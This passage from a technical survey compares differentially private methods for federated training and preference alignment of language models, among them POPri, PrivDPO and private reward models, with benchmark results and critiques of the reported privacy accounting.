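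Jin and colleagues report that dp-sign improved both accuracy and privacy compared with plain signSGD. This comparison makes dp-sign look better than it is, because plain signSGD fails when devices hold very different data, and adding noise partly corrects that failure. They also suggest sending only the largest gradient entries to reduce the privacy loss. Their tests used small image classifiers, where the noise is much smaller relative to each gradient entry than in a language model.

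### POPri: scoring texts instead of training on them

POPri avoids the problem of noisy gradients, because devices do not train at all. They only score texts written by a large language model on the server. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, used Llama 3 8B as the writer. One round works as follows:

1. The server gives the writer 1,800 prompts, each containing a few public texts as examples, and the writer produces ten new texts for each.
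2. A small embedding model turns each of the 18,000 texts into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. The server sends these numbers to the devices.
3. Each device computes the average similarity between each synthetic text and its owner's own texts. It then shortens its list of 18,000 scores to a length of at most 1, which limits any one user's influence.
4. The device adds its share of Gaussian noise, and secure aggregation gives the server only the total.
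5. For each prompt, the server pairs the text with the highest score and the text with the fifth-highest, and trains the writer with DPO to prefer the former.

After the last round, the writer model generates a million texts. The server uses them to train the small model DistilGPT-2, which then runs on the devices. Generating and using these texts causes no further privacy loss, however many there are.

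The fifth-ranked text is a compromise. The writer would learn little from a pair containing the lowest-ranked text, because that text is so unlike the users' data, while noise could easily swap the first- and second-ranked texts. An earlier method, Private Evolution, also has devices score synthetic texts, but the server uses the best ones only as examples in new prompts. Fine-tuning the writer on high-scoring texts alone also did worse than POPri, so the rejected texts contain useful information.

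### How much of the gap POPri closes

Hou and colleagues built the LargeFedBench benchmark from 134,000 speeches in the American, British and Canadian legislatures and 57,000 abstracts of biology papers from bioRxiv. They used only texts published after Llama 3 8B's knowledge cutoff, so Llama could not have memorized them. They measured how often the small model predicts the next token correctly. The table shows results at $\varepsilon=1$ and the share of the gap between no training and non-private training that each method closes.

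| Training | Abstracts | Gap closed | Speeches | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 0% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Private federated training (DP-FTRL) | 28.2% | 2% | 29.0% | 24% |
| Private Evolution | 31.1% | 24% | 27.0% | 1% |
| POPri | 34.8% | 51% | 30.4% | 40% |
| Non-private, all data on the server | 41.5% | 100% | 35.7% | 100% |

In the final abstract, Hou and colleagues give higher figures of up to 58% for POPri, compared with 28% for earlier synthetic-data methods and 3% for private federated learning. The conference's poster page has older figures of 68%, 52% and 10%. The 58% is for the dataset of abstracts, where the accuracies in the main table imply 51%. The 3% also understates private federated training, which closed about a quarter of the gap on the speeches.

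Relaxing the guarantee from $\varepsilon=1$ to $\varepsilon=7$ hardly changed POPri's accuracy, so the remaining gap probably comes from differences between synthetic and real text rather than from the privacy noise. Longer training does not close the gap either, since in one run the synthetic texts were most similar to the real ones in round 7 and then became less similar.

The benchmark treats every speech or abstract as a separate user, so the guarantee would protect one speech by a politician, not the politician's whole record. Hou and colleagues also calculate the noise as if one user could change the total by a length of at most 1, which is right when a user joins or leaves. But their privacy definition compares data sets in which one user has different data, and that can change the total by up to 2. Under that definition, the true $\varepsilon$ could be up to twice as large as they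 state.

With POPri, each device downloads 28 MB and uploads 72 KB per round at 32 bits per number, compared with 328 MB each way when FedAvg trains DistilGPT-2. Uploading one-bit signs for DistilGPT-2 would take 10 MB, over a hundred times POPri's upload. POPri does most of the computation on the server, which needs almost four hours of GPU time per round.

POPri uses DPO but is not yet federated RLHF, because its scores measure whether a text resembles what users write, not whether they like it. Asking users to rate the texts themselves would be impractical, since at five judgments a day a user would need almost ten years to rate 18,000 texts. A small selector on the phone, like FedBiscuit's, could rate them instead. The model that generates the texts also limits what users can express. If it writes only in English, a user whose texts are all in Spanish has to score 18,000 irrelevant texts,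 as Hou and colleagues acknowledge.

### PrivDPO: hiding one choice

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents PrivDPO, which trains on real preference pairs and protects each preference label individually. It assumes the prompts and answers are public, so only the choice between answers needs to be hidden.

The method rests on the form of the DPO gradient. For one pair, the gradient is $-\beta\psi v$, where $\psi=\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight and $v$ is the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. If the user had made the opposite choice, the gradient would be $-\beta(\psi-1)v$. The choice therefore affects a single number, even in a model with billions of weights, and only this number needs noise. PrivDPO replaces $\psi$ with

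$$\tilde\psi=\begin{cases}\psi+\dfrac{1}{e^\varepsilon-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon+1},\\[2ex] \psi-1-\dfrac{1}{e^\varepsilon-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{1}{e^\varepsilon+1}.\end{cases}$$

At $\varepsilon=1$ and zero margin, $\psi$ is 0.5. PrivDPO instead uses 1.08 with probability 0.731 and −1.08 with probability 0.269, which averages 0.5. The opposite choice would give the same two values with the probabilities swapped, so nobody can tell for certain which choice the user made. The updates are noisy but correct on average, and the noise shrinks as the batch grows.

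Plain randomized response, which flips some labels and then runs DPO as usual, lacks this property. At $\varepsilon=1$, it lowers the average weight from $\psi$ to $\psi-0.269$. On a consistently labelled pair, the average push disappears once the margin reaches $\varepsilon$.

The supervised phase before DPO can also leak preferences, because developers normally train on the preferred answers. Jiang and colleagues prevent this by training equally on both answers in each pair.

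### What the guarantee costs in alignment quality

The main tests trained models for one pass over Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The table shows the share of test pairs in which training raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

| Method | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 62.5% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| PrivDPO, $\varepsilon=1$ | 59.8% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
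| Randomized response, $\varepsilon=1$ | 58.8% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| PrivDPO, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 56.9% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| Randomized response, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 54.6% | 58.6% | 59.0% |

PrivDPO lowered scores by 1 to 3 points at $\varepsilon=1$ and by 5 to 6 points at $\varepsilon=0.5$. These are single runs, and results varied by about 1 point between random seeds. When GPT-4.1 compared written answers, PrivDPO at $\varepsilon=0.5$ won 40% to 49% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and 61% to 75% of comparisons with the model before preference training.

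Jiang and colleagues also tried protecting whole records with DP-SGD, the standard method, which limits the length of each example's gradient and adds noise to every entry. This lowered accuracy and slowed training far more, even with a much weaker guarantee of $\varepsilon=16$. Qwen2.5 3B reached 55% accuracy, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO, and training took six times as long.

Another test measured how well an attacker could guess the labels. Training with ordinary DPO on HH-RLHF improved the attacker's guesses about training pairs by 9.8 percentage points more than guesses about unseen pairs. With PrivDPO, the difference was 0.01 points.

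### Flipping each label once, on the phone

PrivDPO draws new randomness whenever it uses a pair, so a second pass over the data doubles $\varepsilon$. Federated DPO reuses the same few pairs for many rounds. At $\varepsilon=1$ per use, 80 rounds could bring the total to $\varepsilon=80$.

A small change avoids this. Let $q=1/(e^\varepsilon+1)$ be the flipping probability in randomized response. Suppose a phone flips each label with this probability once, and stores only the result. For each pair, it then uses

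$$\frac{(1-q)\,g-q\,g'}{1-2q},$$

where $g$ is the DPO gradient for the stored label and $g'$ the gradient for the opposite one. If the label was not flipped, the coefficient of $-\beta v$ is $\psi+q/(1-2q)$, which equals $\psi+1/(e^\varepsilon-1)$. A flipped label likewise gives PrivDPO's other value. For a single use the two procedures are identical, so PrivDPO's advantage over randomized response comes from correcting the bias, not from where the randomness enters.

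If the phone stores the flipped labels and uses them in place of the originals, it can take part in any number of rounds and send full gradients, signs or single votes without revealing more about the original labels. The 1,000 votes in the earlier example would reveal only the stored labels, 27% of which are false. However, the errors no longer average out over repeated passes, so the method needs many pairs from many users.

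Sign compression can undo the correction. For one pair, the corrected gradient has the same signs as the uncorrected gradient for the stored label, so a device that takes signs after every pair gets the same result as randomized response without the correction. To keep the correction, the device has to average the corrected gradients over many pairs before taking signs.

Label privacy also leaves a user's general tastes exposed. If someone prefers the same political party's position in 100 pairs, about 73 of the stored labels will still show that preference at $\varepsilon=1$. If the privacy losses of the labels are simply added, protecting all 100 together at $\varepsilon=1$ would require $\varepsilon=0.01$ per label, and each stored label would then match the user's real choice only 50.25% of the time. Jiang and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work.

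### Privatizing only the reward model

When the prompts are sensitive too, the privacy guarantee has to cover whole records. Cho and Sun add noise only while training the reward model. Everything after that causes no further privacy loss, because the policy depends on the private records only through the reward model.

They freeze a language model and use DP-SGD to train a single linear layer on its output features as the reward model. If the features have length at most $L$, the gradient for one pair has length at most $2L$, so the noise can be small. A policy gradient has no such limit, because the gradient of a log-probability can become very large when the probability is small. The original language model then writes several answers, and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest.

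With $n$ records and $d$ features, Cho and Sun bound the policy's shortfall by

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{\eta d}{n}\Big[1+\frac{1}{n\varepsilon^2}\Big]\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the inverse of the penalty strength $\beta$. The second term in the square brackets is the cost of privacy. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 32,000 records, it is 8,000 times smaller than the first, if the hidden constants are equal. They may not be. The constants depend on how much the features vary in their least informative direction, and for features of limited length this variation shrinks as $d$ grows. The real cost could therefore rise faster with $d$ than the formula suggests.

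In simulations with a known reward, the policy closed 57% of the gap between the reference and the best policy at $\varepsilon=1$, with a strong penalty ($\eta=0.5$) and 1,000 records. Private DPO did much worse than the reference. With a weak penalty ($\eta=2$) and only 100 records, private DPO did better, because the policy then follows the reward model's errors more closely.

Cho and Sun trained on 32,000 HH-RLHF pairs with Gemma 2B. The private reward model ranked 58.9% of test pairs correctly at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 59.7% at $\varepsilon=2$. Private DPO scored about 52%, but on a different measure, the total log-probability of each answer, which tends to favour short answers. The comparison doesn't include a non-private reward model, so it doesn't show how much privacy reduced accuracy. It also doesn't measure the quality of the selected answers. In the one example Cho and Sun give,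 a request for a person's phone number, the system returned an invented number with two or four candidate answers. It returned a refusal with eight or more, but generating that many for every prompt would be slow on a phone.

A server could avoid that delay by using the private reward model to label new pairs and training the policy on them with DPO, without any further privacy loss. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* similarly learns a private model of people's preferences and combines it with public prompts to create synthetic preference data.

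### Who has to be trusted

A guarantee about the finished model does not protect users from the server if the server collects the raw data first.

| Method | Protected unit | Can the server see unprotected data? | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| dp-sign | One record, per message | No | Images |
| FeedSign's private option | One vote, per step | Yes, the raw votes | No preference data |
| POPri | One user | No, with secure aggregation | Text prediction |
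| PrivDPO | One label | Yes | Preferences |
| Private reward model | One record | Yes | Preferences |

Both methods tested on preference data assume a trusted center. Storing flipped labels would remove this assumption from PrivDPO, provided the prompts and answers are not secret. Cho and Sun leave the distributed version of their method to future work. A federation could train their linear layer with few resources, since it has only a few thousand weights, and secure aggregation would again keep the total noise low. POPri's protection from the server also depends on the devices, each of which adds only a share of the noise. If half of them fail to add theirs, the total noise has half the intended variance.

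### Federated learning in products

Hou and colleagues call federated learning the most widely used approach for training models that run on users' devices, citing Google's Gboard phone keyboard and Apple's speech recognition as examples. For Gboard, researchers have also used a large language model to write synthetic chat messages for pretraining, with prompts that specify an imaginary user's age and gender.

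These products use federated learning, but not necessarily federated RLHF. A keyboard that predicts the next word can learn from whatever the user types next, without asking for a judgment. Choosing one of several suggested words is closer to expressing a preference, although people may just tap the word they already had in mind. The examples do not show whether any product trains on such choices, or on ratings of a chatbot's answers, without collecting them centrally.
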